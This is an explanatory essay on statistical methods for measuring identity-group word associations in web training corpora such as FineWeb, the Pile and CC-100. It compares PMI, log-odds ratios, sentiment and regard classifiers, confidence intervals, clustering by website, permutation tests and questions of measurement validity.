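Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a vocabulary word w and a group term g, the formula is:

PMI(w, g) = ln [p(w, g) ÷ (p(w) × p(g))] = ln [p(w | g) ÷ p(w)]

If the auditor counts documents, p(w) is the share of all documents that contain the word, and p(w | g) is the share of the group's documents that do. "Dating" is in 5% of all documents and 10% of A's, so its PMI for A is ln 2, or 0.69. It is in 50% of B's documents, so its PMI for B is ln 10, or 2.30. Counting documents reverses the TF-IDF ranking because a document that repeats "dating" in every line counts no more than one that mentions it once.

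PMI compares each group with the whole collection, so unlike the centred score it can detect associations that all the groups share.

PMI's main weakness is that it inflates the scores of rare words. If a misspelling occurs in only one document, and that document contains A, it is in 1% of A's documents and 0.01% of all documents, so its PMI is ln 100, or 4.61. This is the highest possible score for A, because PMI cannot exceed −ln p(g). Any string found in only one document has a 1% chance of being in one of A's. If the vocabulary had a million such strings, about 10,000 would tie for the top of A's list, far above "dating". FineWeb's threshold of two occurrences makes little difference to averaged TF-IDF, but it would be much too low for PMI.

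Normalised PMI (nPMI) divides PMI by −ln p(w, g). It is 1 for two words that always occur together, 0 for independent words, and close to −1 for words that rarely occur together. "Dating" has an nPMI of 0.10 for A and 0.43 for B. The misspelling's score falls from a PMI of 4.61 to an nPMI of 0.50, which is still higher than both scores for "dating". Normalising reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it, so the auditor still needs a minimum count.

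Hugging Face chose nPMI for its Data Measurements Tool to find "problematic stereotypes" about identity groups. The tool takes a word's nPMI with one identity term and subtracts its nPMI with another, so a positive result means that the word is more strongly associated with the first term. In a copy of the tool's code, the comparison keeps only words that occur at least once with each term. This would exclude the most one-sided words, such as a slur that appears with one term and never with the other.

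Another problem with nPMI is that it depends on how common the group term is. If a word appears in 1% of all documents and in 10% of the documents that name each of two groups, its PMI is 2.30 for both. But if one group's name appears in one document in 50 and the other's in one in 50,000, the word's nPMI is 0.37 for the common name and 0.18 for the rare one. An auditor who compared "man" with "non-binary" could find weaker associations for "non-binary" just because fewer pages mention it.

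The code from Hugging Face (2021) avoids this problem, apparently by accident. The normaliser should contain p(w | g) × p(g), which equals p(w, g), but the code multiplies p(w | g) by p(w) instead. With that formula, the word in the last example would score 0.33 for both groups. The result isn't really nPMI, so it can't be compared with scores from other software, but it may be fairer to groups of different sizes.

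### Telling a difference from chance

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measured bias as the difference between two PMIs. The word's overall frequency cancels out, which leaves a simple ratio:

PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = ln [p(w | A) ÷ p(w | B)]

They applied this to English Wikipedia, with eight female words for A, eight male words for B and a window of ten words. "Nurse" scored 1.316. Unlike a centred TF-IDF score of 0.004, this score can be converted to a ratio of probabilities. Since e^1.316 is about 3.73, a word near a female term was 3.73 times as likely to be "nurse" as a word near a male term.

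The ratio also has a margin of error. If the word w is rare around both groups, the ratio is close to an odds ratio, and the standard error of its logarithm is approximately √(1/f_A + 1/f_B), where f_A and f_B are the number of times w occurs near A and near B. The 95% confidence interval for the logarithm extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

The interval is wide when the counts are small. If two groups have equally many documents, and a word occurs in two of A's and one of B's, the difference in PMI is 0.69 and the interval runs from −1.71 to 3.09, so the word could easily be more associated with B. With counts of 2,000 and 1,000, the difference is the same but the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.77. The interval helps with the inflation of rare words, because the auditor can ignore any word whose interval includes zero.

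"Dating" isn't rare in the invented collection, so the approximation is poor and the odds ratio itself is a better choice. The odds of finding the word are 10 to 90 in A's documents and 50 to 50 in B's. The log-odds ratio is −2.20, with an interval from −2.96 to −1.44, so B's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But this calculation assumes that the documents are independent. If the 50 documents in B that contain the word were copies of five pages, the true uncertainty would be much greater.

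Some researchers instead use a permutation test, which shuffles the words between the female and male lists many times and checks how often the shuffled lists differ by as much as the real ones. Valentini and colleagues found that this test works badly with short lists. When they ran it on occupations, using a score based on word embeddings, only two occupations had scores significantly different from zero. With the PMI score and the odds ratio test, most occupations did, even after correcting for the number of tests. A permutation test is useless with one word per group, as in FineWeb, because swapping "man" and "woman" only changes the sign of the difference.

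Embeddings can link two words that never occur together but appear in similar contexts. This helps when text is scarce or writers use many synonyms, but nobody can trace the resulting score to particular passages. PMI counts only direct co-occurrences, so an auditor can look up the sentences behind a high score. Valentini and colleagues suggest adding synonyms to the word lists to make up for the associations PMI misses.

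PMI seems to be only slightly less accurate than two embedding methods. The team compared each occupation's score with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. The correlation was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for each embedding method. PMI's correlation rose to 0.79 when the team gave less weight to occupations with uncertain PMI scores.

### The Pile's rate difference

Gao and colleagues counted which words occur in the same sentence as "he" and "she" in the Pile. Their score was:

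(rate of co-occurrence with "he" − rate of co-occurrence with "she") × √(frequency of the word)

Gao and colleagues don't define "rate", which could mean the share of a word's sentences that contain "he" or the share of "he" sentences that contain the word. The square root makes more sense with the first meaning. The sampling error of a share shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so multiplying by that root produces something like a test statistic. Using the first meaning and document counts, "dating" scores (10/500 − 50/500) × √500 = −1.79, which favours B.

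A score defined this way needs a correction for how common the group terms are, and the paper doesn't mention one. If 20% of all sentences contain "he" and 10% contain "she", a word with no connection to gender will still have a rate difference of about 0.10. If the word occurs in 10,000 sentences, it will score 10 in favour of men.

The published lists contain the 15 highest-scoring adjectives and adverbs for each group. "Military", "political" and "criminal" lean towards "he", while "little", "married", "sexual" and "happy" lean towards "she". Some entries are probably parts of names or titles. "General" comes first for "he" but may often be a military rank, and "united" is more likely to come from "United States" than from descriptions of men.

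The lists for religion and race are noisier. "Radical" stands out for "muslim" and "rational" for "atheist", but the words for "buddhist" include "static" and "udisplaycontext", which looks like computer code. The square root doesn't necessarily keep such strings out. A string that occurs in four sentences, all of which mention Buddhists, could score 1 × √4 = 2. A word that occurs in 10,000 sentences would get the same score with a rate difference of only 0.02, but many ordinary words have a smaller difference than that. Gao and colleagues acknowledge another limitation: "religious" is high on the list for "atheist" because people discuss atheism in arguments about religion, not because they describe atheists as religious.

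### The log-odds ratio with a prior

Political scientists have a similar problem when they look for the words that distinguish two parties. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared several methods on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted each word's share of the Republicans' words from its share of the Democrats' words, the top Democratic word was "to" and the top Republican word was "the". Neither word is partisan, but differences in share vary more by chance for very common words. In two samples of 100,000 words, the standard error of the difference is 0.045 percentage points for a word that makes up 1% of the text, and a tenth of that for a word that makes up 0.01%.

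Monroe and colleagues got almost identical results from a version of TF-IDF that doesn't take the logarithm of word counts. The FineWeb audit's centred scores are also differences between averages, so common words on its lists, such as "just", "said" and "like", may rank where they do partly because they are frequent. But a term such as "old" has hundreds of thousands of pages, so small differences in style or topic are a more likely reason than chance.

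Many auditors remove common words with a stop list. Monroe and colleagues argue that the problem is the words' frequency, not their grammatical role. A stop list would delete "her", which has political meaning in a debate on abortion. It would also move "Senate" up the list of Democratic words, where it belongs no more than "to" does.

They recommend methods that pull uncertain estimates towards a neutral value. One of these, which other researchers have widely adopted, is the log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior. It adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both sets of text before comparing them:

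δ(w) = ln [(y₁ + a) ÷ (n₁ + a₀ − y₁ − a)] − ln [(y₂ + a) ÷ (n₂ + a₀ − y₂ − a)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the sets' total word counts. The prior adds a to the word's count and a₀ to the total word count in each set. The auditor then divides δ by its standard deviation, approximately √(1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)), to get a z-score.

Researchers set the prior in different ways. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, a 2026 paper that compares two groups of texts, uses an uninformative prior, which gives every word the same small a. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), which compares newspapers from the northern and southern United States, uses an informative prior. It sets each word's a to the word's frequency in the entire corpus, which pulls the word towards that frequency.

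To apply the formula to "dating", suppose that every document has 1,000 words. The word then occurs 2,000 times in A's 100,000 words and 500 times in B's. Without a prior, the log-odds ratio is ln(2,000/98,000) − ln(500/99,500), or about 1.40, so A is ahead again. If the other 440 documents with "dating" contain it ten times each, it occurs 6,900 times in the whole collection of 10 million words.

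A prior of 10,000 words, in the same proportions as the collection, adds 6.9 occurrences of "dating" to each group. The ratio barely changes, to 1.39, and the z-score is 28. A misspelling that occurs twice in A's documents and nowhere else gets a much larger ratio, 6.91, but a z-score of only 0.3. Without the prior, its ratio would be infinite. Sorting by z-score therefore puts "dating" far ahead of the misspelling, whereas PMI ranked the misspelling higher.

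The size of the prior also affects the score. If the auditor uses the full counts for the collection, the prior is 100 times as large as either group's text, and the ratio for "dating" falls from 1.40 to 0.18. Readers can't easily compare published scores unless they know how many imaginary words each prior adds.

A z-score of 28 also greatly exaggerates the evidence, because the formula treats A's 2,000 occurrences as independent when they come from ten documents, which could all belong to one dating company. In very large corpora, even small differences produce high z-scores. If two groups have equal amounts of text and a word occurs about a million times in each, a difference of 1% gives a z-score of about 7. Nearly every common word will then differ "significantly" between groups, so the auditor should report the ratio as well as the z-score.

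In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare the English part of CC-100, a corpus from Common Crawl, with Wikipedia. They had trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on these corpora. They counted how often occupation names occur with male and female pronouns in each corpus. A positive score means that a pairing is more typical of CC-100, and a negative score means that it is more typical of Wikipedia.

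| Occupation | z-score with male pronouns | z-score with female pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| "professor" | −4.14 | 1.33 |
| "teacher" | −3.37 | 2.47 |
| "nurse" | −0.25 | 2.87 |
| "model" | −1.00 | −1.64 |

Ali and colleagues treat scores beyond about ±1.645 as significant, which includes five of the eight in this table. That threshold is too lenient, because each score would have a 10% chance of passing it even if the two corpora did not differ. Their list apparently has 28 occupations, each with two scores, so we would expect five or six of the 56 scores to pass by chance. A threshold corrected for 56 tests would be about 3.3, and only the male scores for "professor" and "teacher" exceed it. These two results are still good evidence that Wikipedia pairs both jobs with men more than CC-100 does. The team suggests this may be because a large majority of Wikipedia biographies are about men.

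### Counting documents or counting words

PMI appears to favour B and the log-odds ratio A because of a difference in what the auditor counts. Each score can be calculated with either unit. This table gives A's score minus B's, so a negative number means that "dating" looks more associated with B. The rate difference already compares A with B, so the table gives it unchanged.

| Score | Counting documents | Counting words |
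|---|---|---|
| Mean TF-IDF | −1.20 | +0.045 |
| PMI | −1.61 | +1.39 |
| Rate difference × √frequency | −1.79 | +18.1 |
| Log-odds ratio, no prior | −2.20 | +1.40 |

All four formulas favour B when the auditor counts documents and A when counting words. (The document version of TF-IDF gives a word its IDF if it is present and zero otherwise.) Counting documents measures how many of a group's documents contain the word, while counting words measures how much of the group's text it takes up. Documents are the better unit for questions such as whether people tend to mention dating when they write about Jews, because one company's adverts can't outweigh everyone else's text. Word counts may be closer to what a model learns from, since the training objective applies to every token.

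The formula can also change which group looks more associated with a word, though it doesn't in this example because the two groups are the same size. When one group's name is much more common, nPMI tends to favour that group, and so does the Pile's score if it lacks a correction. The formula has a larger effect on which words top a group's list. Subtraction favours common words, while ratios favour rare ones. To check whether a finding depends on these choices, an auditor could compute two or three scores with both units and look for words that rank highly every time.

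### The tone of the surrounding text

Some auditors measure sentiment, which is how positive or negative the language is, because none of these scores captures it. Gao and colleagues took the words that co-occur with each group term, looked up their values in a sentiment dictionary and averaged them. They found no significant difference between "he" and "she", although the two pronouns co-occur with very different words. Among religious terms, "Buddhist" had the most positive average, followed by "Hindu", "Christian", "Atheist", "Muslim" and "Jew". The averages for racial groups were −0.148 for Black people, −0.114 for white people, −0.028 for Asian people and −0.024 for Hispanic people.

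Elazar and colleagues repeated the analysis on nine corpora, including the Pile, and got the opposite sign. Sentences with most of the demographic terms were neutral or weakly positive on average. Elazar and colleagues think the results differ because they scored whole sentences, while Gao and colleagues scored only the words that co-occurred most often with each term. The two teams also used different software to assign the sentiment values. A sentiment score of zero has no fixed meaning, so a negative average doesn't by itself show that a corpus is hostile to a group, and it is safer to compare groups within one analysis.

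One such comparison did hold up. Elazar and colleagues found that sentences with terms containing "black" were more negative than the others in all nine corpora, and Black people also had the lowest average score of the four racial groups in the Pile analysis. The gap may reflect how people write about Black people, including news reports about racism and police violence, but it could also come partly from the software. Elazar and colleagues' tool assigns values to individual words by default. If it rates "black" as negative because of phrases like "a black mood", it would lower the score of every sentence that describes someone as Black, which would also explain why the gap appeared in every corpus. Replacing "black" with a neutral placeholder before scoring would show whether the word itself lowers the scores.

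Ali and colleagues used a classifier trained on tweets to score sentences that mention any of about 50 identity groups. For nearly every group, the sentences in CC-100 were more negative than those in Wikipedia. Encyclopedia articles are supposed to have a neutral tone whatever their subject, so the difference may not be specific to these groups. To show that CC-100 is harsher about them in particular, the team would also have had to compare sentences from both corpora that mention none of the groups.

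A more basic problem is that sentiment scores don't show whom a sentence is positive or negative about. "Gunmen attacked a Muslim family on their way home" is very negative, but it isn't negative about Muslims.

### Regard

Regard is the social standing that a text gives to a group or its members, whatever the text's general tone. Researchers first used it to study text written by language models. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied it to Common Crawl in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*. They note that existing studies of pretraining data, including the FineWeb audit, overlooked it.

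The IBM Research team began with 97 keywords in ten classes, which cover nationality, religion, race, disability, gender, diet, wealth and whether a person lives in a city. They sampled more than three million English documents and split them into sentences. A program searched the sentences for the keywords, and two small classifiers did the rest.

The first classifier checks whether the keyword refers to a person. It receives the sentence and a short definition, such as "a person of asian race/ethnicity". With that definition, it should accept "Asian visitors" but reject "Asian cuisine". For other keywords, it should reject sentences about blind dates, female fireflies and a photographer whose first name is Christian. To train it, Udagawa and colleagues had Mixtral-8x22B, a large language model, label 1,000 sentences per keyword.

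The small classifier agreed with Mixtral at a kappa of about 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People also labelled sentences for a few keywords, and their agreement with one another and with the models was similar, between 0.56 and 0.70. So the classifier does about as well as a person, but even people often disagree on whether a keyword refers to a person. The classifier should still remove most of the mentions of cuisine and fireflies that a plain word search would count.

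The second classifier labels the regard for the person or group as positive, neutral or negative. To train it, another version of Mixtral labelled up to 50,000 sentences per keyword. On a test set checked by two versions of Mixtral, the classifier's overall F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.91. The score was 0.82 when each category counted equally, so the classifier is probably worse at the rarer labels. Both scores measure how well the classifier matches Mixtral's labels, so they don't show how often people from the groups concerned would agree with it.

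Udagawa and colleagues first scored associations without using regard, on up to 100,000 sentences per keyword. They divided the probability that a word occurs in a sentence about one group by the average of that probability over all groups in the class. This resembles FineWeb's centred score, but with division instead of subtraction. They kept only words among the 20,000 most frequent for every group in the class, which excludes misspellings but also any slur or stereotype used for only one group.

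They then added regard by taking the smaller of two ratios:

score = min [p(w | a) ÷ average over groups, p(r | w, a) ÷ average over regard labels]

Here a is the group, w is the word and r is the regard label. A word scores highly for negative regard only if it is unusually frequent near the group and the sentences containing both are mostly negative about the group. The three label probabilities add up to 1, so their average is always one third, and the second ratio is three times the share of sentences with that label. If a word is eight times as common near a group as on average, and 70% of the sentences containing both are negative, its score is the smaller of 8 and 2.1, which is 2.1. No score can exceed 3, however strong the association.

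The lists that use regard scores are easier to interpret. By frequency alone, the top words for "arab" were mostly names such as "palestinian" and "syrian". The positive-regard list included "generosity" and "hospitality", and the negative-regard list included "terrorist" and "bomb". For "white", "supremacist" topped both the frequency list and the negative-regard list.

White people had the highest rate of negative regard of the seven racial and ethnic groups, at over 20% of the sentences about them. Writers don't usually mention that someone is white, so many of the sentences that mention it probably come from stories about racism or crime. The high rate therefore doesn't show that Common Crawl is especially hostile to white people.

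The negative list for "black" raises doubts about the classifier because it includes "fatally", "cops", "breathe" and "shot", which suggest reports of police killings. In many of these reports the Black person is the victim, and the writer may be sympathetic. If the classifier labels such sentences as negative regard, it makes the same mistake as a sentiment score. Some of the sentences may describe suspects, so someone would have to read a sample to find out how common this error is.

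Udagawa and colleagues also tested the scores against SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about nationalities. They checked how many of its stereotypes for 53 nationalities appeared among the highest-scoring words.

| Stereotypes found | Frequency only | Frequency and regard |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, in the top 100 words | 9.6% | 17.7% |
| Negative, in the top 500 words | 25.0% | 47.1% |
| Positive, in the top 100 words | 4.0% | 7.8% |
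| Positive, in the top 500 words | 15.8% | 24.7% |

Adding regard raised the share of negative stereotypes found in every case, and nearly doubled it in most. Part of the gain is automatic, because words from negative sentences will include more negative stereotypes than words from all sentences. A fairer comparison would first use an ordinary sentiment dictionary to remove pleasant and neutral words from the frequency list. Even with regard, the top 500 words missed more than half of the negative stereotypes. Some of these may be rare in Common Crawl, and others may take several words to express.

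Regard could still be useful for FineWeb. Sentences advertising Jewish singles would probably be labeled neutral, so "dating" should drop out of both the positive and the negative lists for "jewish", leaving words from sentences that express an opinion. The extra work is moderate because the large model labels only the training sentences and the small classifiers label the rest. The team also used the labels to discard negative sentences, which sharply reduced pairings such as "white" with "supremacist".

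### The scores compared

| Score | Needs | Favours | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred mean TF-IDF | Word counts per document and several group terms | Common words and, in most versions, pages that repeat a word | Associations that all the groups share |
| PMI | Counts of documents or words | Rare words | Whether the counts are large enough to trust, unless the auditor adds an interval |
| nPMI | The same counts as PMI | Rare words, though less than PMI, and common groups | Equal associations for groups of unequal size |
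| Rate difference × √frequency | Counts of sentences | Common words and, without a correction, common groups | How many times likelier a word is near one group |
| Log-odds ratio with a prior, as a z-score | Word counts and a choice of prior | Words with high counts | Whether a few pages supply most of the occurrences |
| Sentiment | A dictionary or classifier | Groups that appear in cheerful contexts | Whom the tone is about |
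| Regard | A filter for word senses and a trained classifier | Opinions expressed within one sentence | Opinions that build up over several sentences, and the classifier's own bias |

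## Whether a high score is reliable and what it means

Whichever score an auditor uses, they need to know whether a word at the top of a group's list would also rank there in another sample (reliability) and whether its rank shows bias (validity). A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, "dating" might top the list for "jewish" in every sample of FineWeb without being evidence of what anyone thinks of Jews.

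### A mean that rests on ten pages

In the invented example, term A's mean of 0.060 for "dating" comes from ten pages that score 0.60 and 90 that score zero. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number, here 0.181/√100 = 0.018. The 95% confidence interval for A's mean runs from 0.025 to 0.095. B's mean of 0.015 has a standard error of 0.0015, because B's pages all score either 0.03 or zero. The difference between the two means is 0.045, or about 2.5 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant.

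This calculation treats every page as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that A's ten dating pages come from one website, which fills in the same template with the names of ten cities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for scores that come in clusters like this. He wrote it for tests of language models that ask several questions about the same passage, but it works equally well for pages from the same site:

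clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

n is the number of pages, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different pages from the same site. Each of the ten pages scores 0.54 above the mean, and there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, so the sum is 90 × 0.54² = 26.2. The standard error rises to √(0.00033 + 0.00262) = 0.054, three times the earlier figure. A's lead over B is now less than one standard error. Miller also found a threefold increase on a real reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

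The right figure depends on what the auditor wants to know. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, cites work by economists showing that whether to cluster depends on how the sample was drawn as well as on how alike the members of a cluster are. If an auditor draws pages at random from FineWeb, 0.018 correctly describes how much A's mean would vary between samples. The template pages make up a tenth of A's pages in the corpus, so they will make up about a tenth in most samples. But if the auditor wants to know how people write about A, or what another crawl would contain, the site is a single observation and 0.054 is the better figure.

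FineWeb's tables have no intervals of either kind, and the appendix doesn't state how many websites each group's pages come from, but we can still work out a rough upper limit on the standard error. If the team scaled each page's scores to length 1, no page can score above 1. The standard deviation behind the mean of 0.212 for "dating" near "jewish" is then at most √(0.212 × 0.788) = 0.41. With 10,000 independent pages, the standard error would be at most 0.004, far below the centred score of 0.069. If those pages came from 100 websites that each repeated a single page 100 times, the limit would be 0.041, and the score of 0.069 could be due to chance.

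Pages from the same site are probably neither fully independent nor identical. To account for this, survey statisticians multiply the variance by Kish's design effect, 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of pages per site and ρ is the correlation between pages from the same site. With 100 pages per site, even a ρ of 0.2 gives a design effect of 20.8, which makes the standard error 4.6 times what it would be for independent pages. The correction becomes unreliable when there are few sites, and *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters (here, sites) as the usual minimum. Of the FineWeb gender terms, "non-binary" is the most likely to fall below that minimum.

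### Resampling whole websites

With the clustered standard error, the interval for A runs from −0.05 to 0.17, but a mean TF-IDF can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals from this kind of formula when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the old one, avoids impossible values. FineWeb stores each page's address, so an auditor could run it as follows:

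1. Group the sampled pages by website.
2. Draw websites at random until there are as many as in the original sample, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
3. Take all the pages of the drawn websites, including repeats, and recalculate the word's mean for every group term in the category and then its centred scores.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

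If A's other 90 pages each come from a different website, A has 91 sites, and about 37% of the resamples will miss the dating site and give "dating" a mean of zero. The middle 95% of the means runs from 0 to about 0.15, so the auditor could not say that A is more associated with dating than B.

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from 409 works of British fiction, in which male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times. A chi-squared test, which assumes that all words are independent, gives a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that a difference this large would almost never arise by chance. But all 408 uses by men are in one book, and only four books by women contain the name. When the team resampled whole books, the p-value was 0.78.

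To see how often such errors occur, Lijffijt and colleagues randomly split 400 of the texts in half 500 times and tested 3,302 words each time. Any difference between random halves is due to chance, so a sound test should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chi-squared test failed this check for 57.6% of the words, including very common ones. The bootstrap failed for 3.6%, all of them infrequent or concentrated in a few texts.

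Websites are imperfect units because a blogging platform hosts thousands of unrelated authors under one address, and a dating company can run the same template under dozens of addresses. An auditor could handle the repeated templates by grouping pages that share a lot of text, using the MinHash method used to build FineWeb but with a looser threshold.

FineWeb also keeps its crawls separate, so an auditor could compare the scores from, say, 2016 and 2023. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call this test-retest reliability and note that a change in the scores may reflect a change in the thing measured. Similar scores can also mislead, because the same template may be in both crawls. Splitting the websites into two halves and comparing the lists from each is a stricter test.

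### Shuffling the group labels

A permutation test asks how large a gap between two groups would arise if the group made no difference. The earlier kind, which shuffles lists of group words, is useless with one word per group, but an auditor can shuffle the labels of the pages instead. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests*, sets out such a test for comparing word frequencies in two collections of documents. Adapted to group terms, it has four steps:

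1. Put the pages for both terms in one pool, leaving any page that contains both terms in both sets.
2. Remove the labels from the other pages and deal them out again at random, keeping the number with each label the same.
3. Recalculate the difference between the two means.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one.

In the invented example, the p-value for "dating" is about 0.02 when pages are shuffled individually, but close to 1 when the ten template pages are shuffled as a unit. In the second case, whichever group receives the dating site leads by roughly 0.06, so almost every shuffle produces a gap as large as the observed 0.045.

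The test assumes that the two sets would contain similar documents if the group made no difference. Mildenberger advises against using it on a mixture of web forums, tweets and newspaper articles, and FineWeb is a similar mixture. A small p-value might only mean that "atheist" appears on more forum pages than "christian". Shuffling labels only among pages of the same format would help control for this.

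An auditor who tests 100,000 words at the 5% level should expect about 5,000 false positives. *evalci* (2026), a program for comparing test results of language models, applies standard corrections for this to every comparison, including those the user doesn't intend to report. The simplest correction, dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0000005, which would take millions of shuffles. It is easier to pick 20 words from one half of the websites and test only those on the other half.

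Some linguists reject such tests altogether. Koplenig (2019), in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, argues that a collection of texts doesn't meet the assumptions needed to draw conclusions about a whole language. This is a good objection to claims about English or the web, since Common Crawl isn't a random sample of either. It is weaker against claims about FineWeb, because anyone can draw a random sample from it. An auditor who counted every page of FineWeb would have no sampling error in claims about FineWeb, but would still have to interpret the counts.

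### How different texts produce the same count

A sentence that condemns a stereotype, such as "It's nonsense that old people can't learn to use computers", counts the same as one that asserts it. Even software that analyses grammar has trouble telling the two apart. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, describe a program that extracts general knowledge from text. It produced 126 instances of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, and Gordon and Van Durme suggest that denials of the claim may be one source of such errors.

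A page's topic also adds words unrelated to anyone's opinion of a group. "The Hindu temple reopened after the monsoon" links "hindu" to "monsoon" because many Hindus live in India. The dating pages in FineWeb are probably an extreme case, in which the topic is a product.

Writers also report what is unusual and leave out what readers already know. Gordon and Van Durme call the resulting gap between text and reality reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. People in the text "were late" 15 times as often as they "were on time". The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 aeroplane crashes in 2006, but plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. That is roughly 2,700 times as many mentions per crash, though the text also covers other years and countries.

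The same thing happens when people describe other people. The phrase "brown hair" is only 1.6 times as common as "red hair" in that text, although far more people have brown hair. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers are less likely to mention an object's colour if it has only one typical colour. An association can therefore mean the opposite of what it suggests. "She is the first woman to command a submarine" puts "woman" near "submarine" because almost all submarine commanders have been men. Models don't necessarily repeat the distortion. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that very large language models can overcome some forms of it when asked for the typical colours of objects.

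A factual pattern and a prejudice can also produce the same count. "The judge sent the man to prison" describes something that happens to men more often than to women, while "Any man you meet belongs in prison" expresses a prejudice, but each adds one co-occurrence of "man" and "prison". Researchers could compare the corpus with conviction figures to see whether it exaggerates the link, but even an accurate proportion can harm someone if people or software apply it to an individual.

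Low scores can also mislead. Suppose that 100,000 pages contain "muslim", that 50 of them come from a hate forum, and that a slur scores 0.30 on each of those 50 and 0 on the rest. The slur's mean score is 50 × 0.30/100,000 = 0.00015, which FineWeb's tables would print as 0.000. Counting hateful words also misses hateful sentences that contain none, such as "Every Hindu in this town should be made to leave".

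### Measuring the thing you mean

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in fairness research result from a mismatch between an abstract concept and the number used to measure it. One of their examples is software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, which used the cost of past care to measure need. Black patients had often cost less than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care, and in one model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. In a corpus audit, the concept is bias and the number is a difference between mean TF-IDF scores.

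They divide validity into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree. Five of these are useful here.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Answer for FineWeb's centred scores |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly; "gender" near "non-binary" does, while "just" near "old" is hard to interpret |
| Content | Does the score cover everything that the auditor means by bias? | No; it leaves out how often the text mentions a group and what it claims about the group |
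| Convergent | Does the score agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Unknown, because nobody has established such a measure |
| Discriminant | Does the score also pick up other things? | Yes, especially topics and adverts |
| Predictive | Does the score predict anything outside the text? | Only experiments on models can show whether it predicts their behaviour |

What counts as evidence that a score is valid depends on what the auditor means by bias. For example, the PMI scores that Valentini and colleagues calculated for occupations tended to rise with the share of women in each occupation. This correlation supports the score if bias means any difference in how text presents men and women, but it is a reason for doubt if bias means prejudice, because it suggests that the score largely reflects how many women work in each occupation.

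*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) found that many researchers never say which meaning they intend. The survey compared the stated motives of 146 papers on bias in language technology with what each paper measured. Sixteen per cent gave only a vague motive or none. Thirty papers cited unfair allocation of things like jobs and credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The survey left out papers that use language technology to measure bias in text, so it isn't direct evidence about corpus audits, but its main recommendation to explain what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why applies to them too.

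The FineWeb audit names a harm for one result, the association between "young" and "women", which it connects with the infantilizing of women, citing outside research. It names no harm for the association between "jewish" and "dating". Someone could argue that a model might come to treat Jewish identity as a dating preference, or that the adverts crowd out other text about Jews. Checking for the first harm requires testing a model, while checking for the second requires only measuring the share of pages that are adverts.

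Later work has extended both papers. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that Jacobs and Wallach were mainly concerned with software that makes decisions about people, and applies similar ideas to measures of bias in language models. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) examines three measures of stereotyping in generated text, one of which compares the words used for different groups. The three measures use scales that can't be compared, and none has a threshold for an acceptable result. The FineWeb audit also lacks a threshold when it calls its associations "not strong".

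The 2025 paper recommends that researchers start with a statement of the form "We want to measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". For FineWeb, an accurate statement would be something like "the difference in prominence of a word, on pages that contain each group term, from English web text". This describes a skewed association, and an auditor would need evidence beyond the counts to name the concept as "prejudice".

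### The case for counting anyway

A defender of the method can accept all this and still recommend it as a quick way to pick out words for closer study. It needs no trained classifier. *Toward Valid Measurement* criticizes a measure based on sentiment because the sentiment model adds its own biases, is hard to explain, and can miss patronizing praise. The steps of a word count are all visible, and two auditors who use the same pages and settings will get the same numbers.

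An auditor can also trace a count to the pages behind it. If "essay" stands out for "hindu", they can list the pages that contain both words, sorted by how much each adds to the score, and probably find the explanation within an hour. This is a large advantage over a classifier's output, but only if someone reads the pages. The FineWeb tables did not include example passages.

The strongest argument, in my view of the evidence so far, would be discovery.

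A count over the whole vocabulary can find associations nobody suspected, whereas many other tests cover only the stereotypes the auditor lists in advance. For example, "personals" is near the top of the table for "buddhist", though few people would have thought to test it.

A screening test should miss little, because a later check can remove false alarms but can't recover what the test missed. Co-occurrence counts miss little when a pattern is spread over many pages, but not when abuse is rare. A long list of skewed words is therefore worth investigating, but a corpus with a short list may still contain abuse that the counts missed.

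### Which check answers which objection

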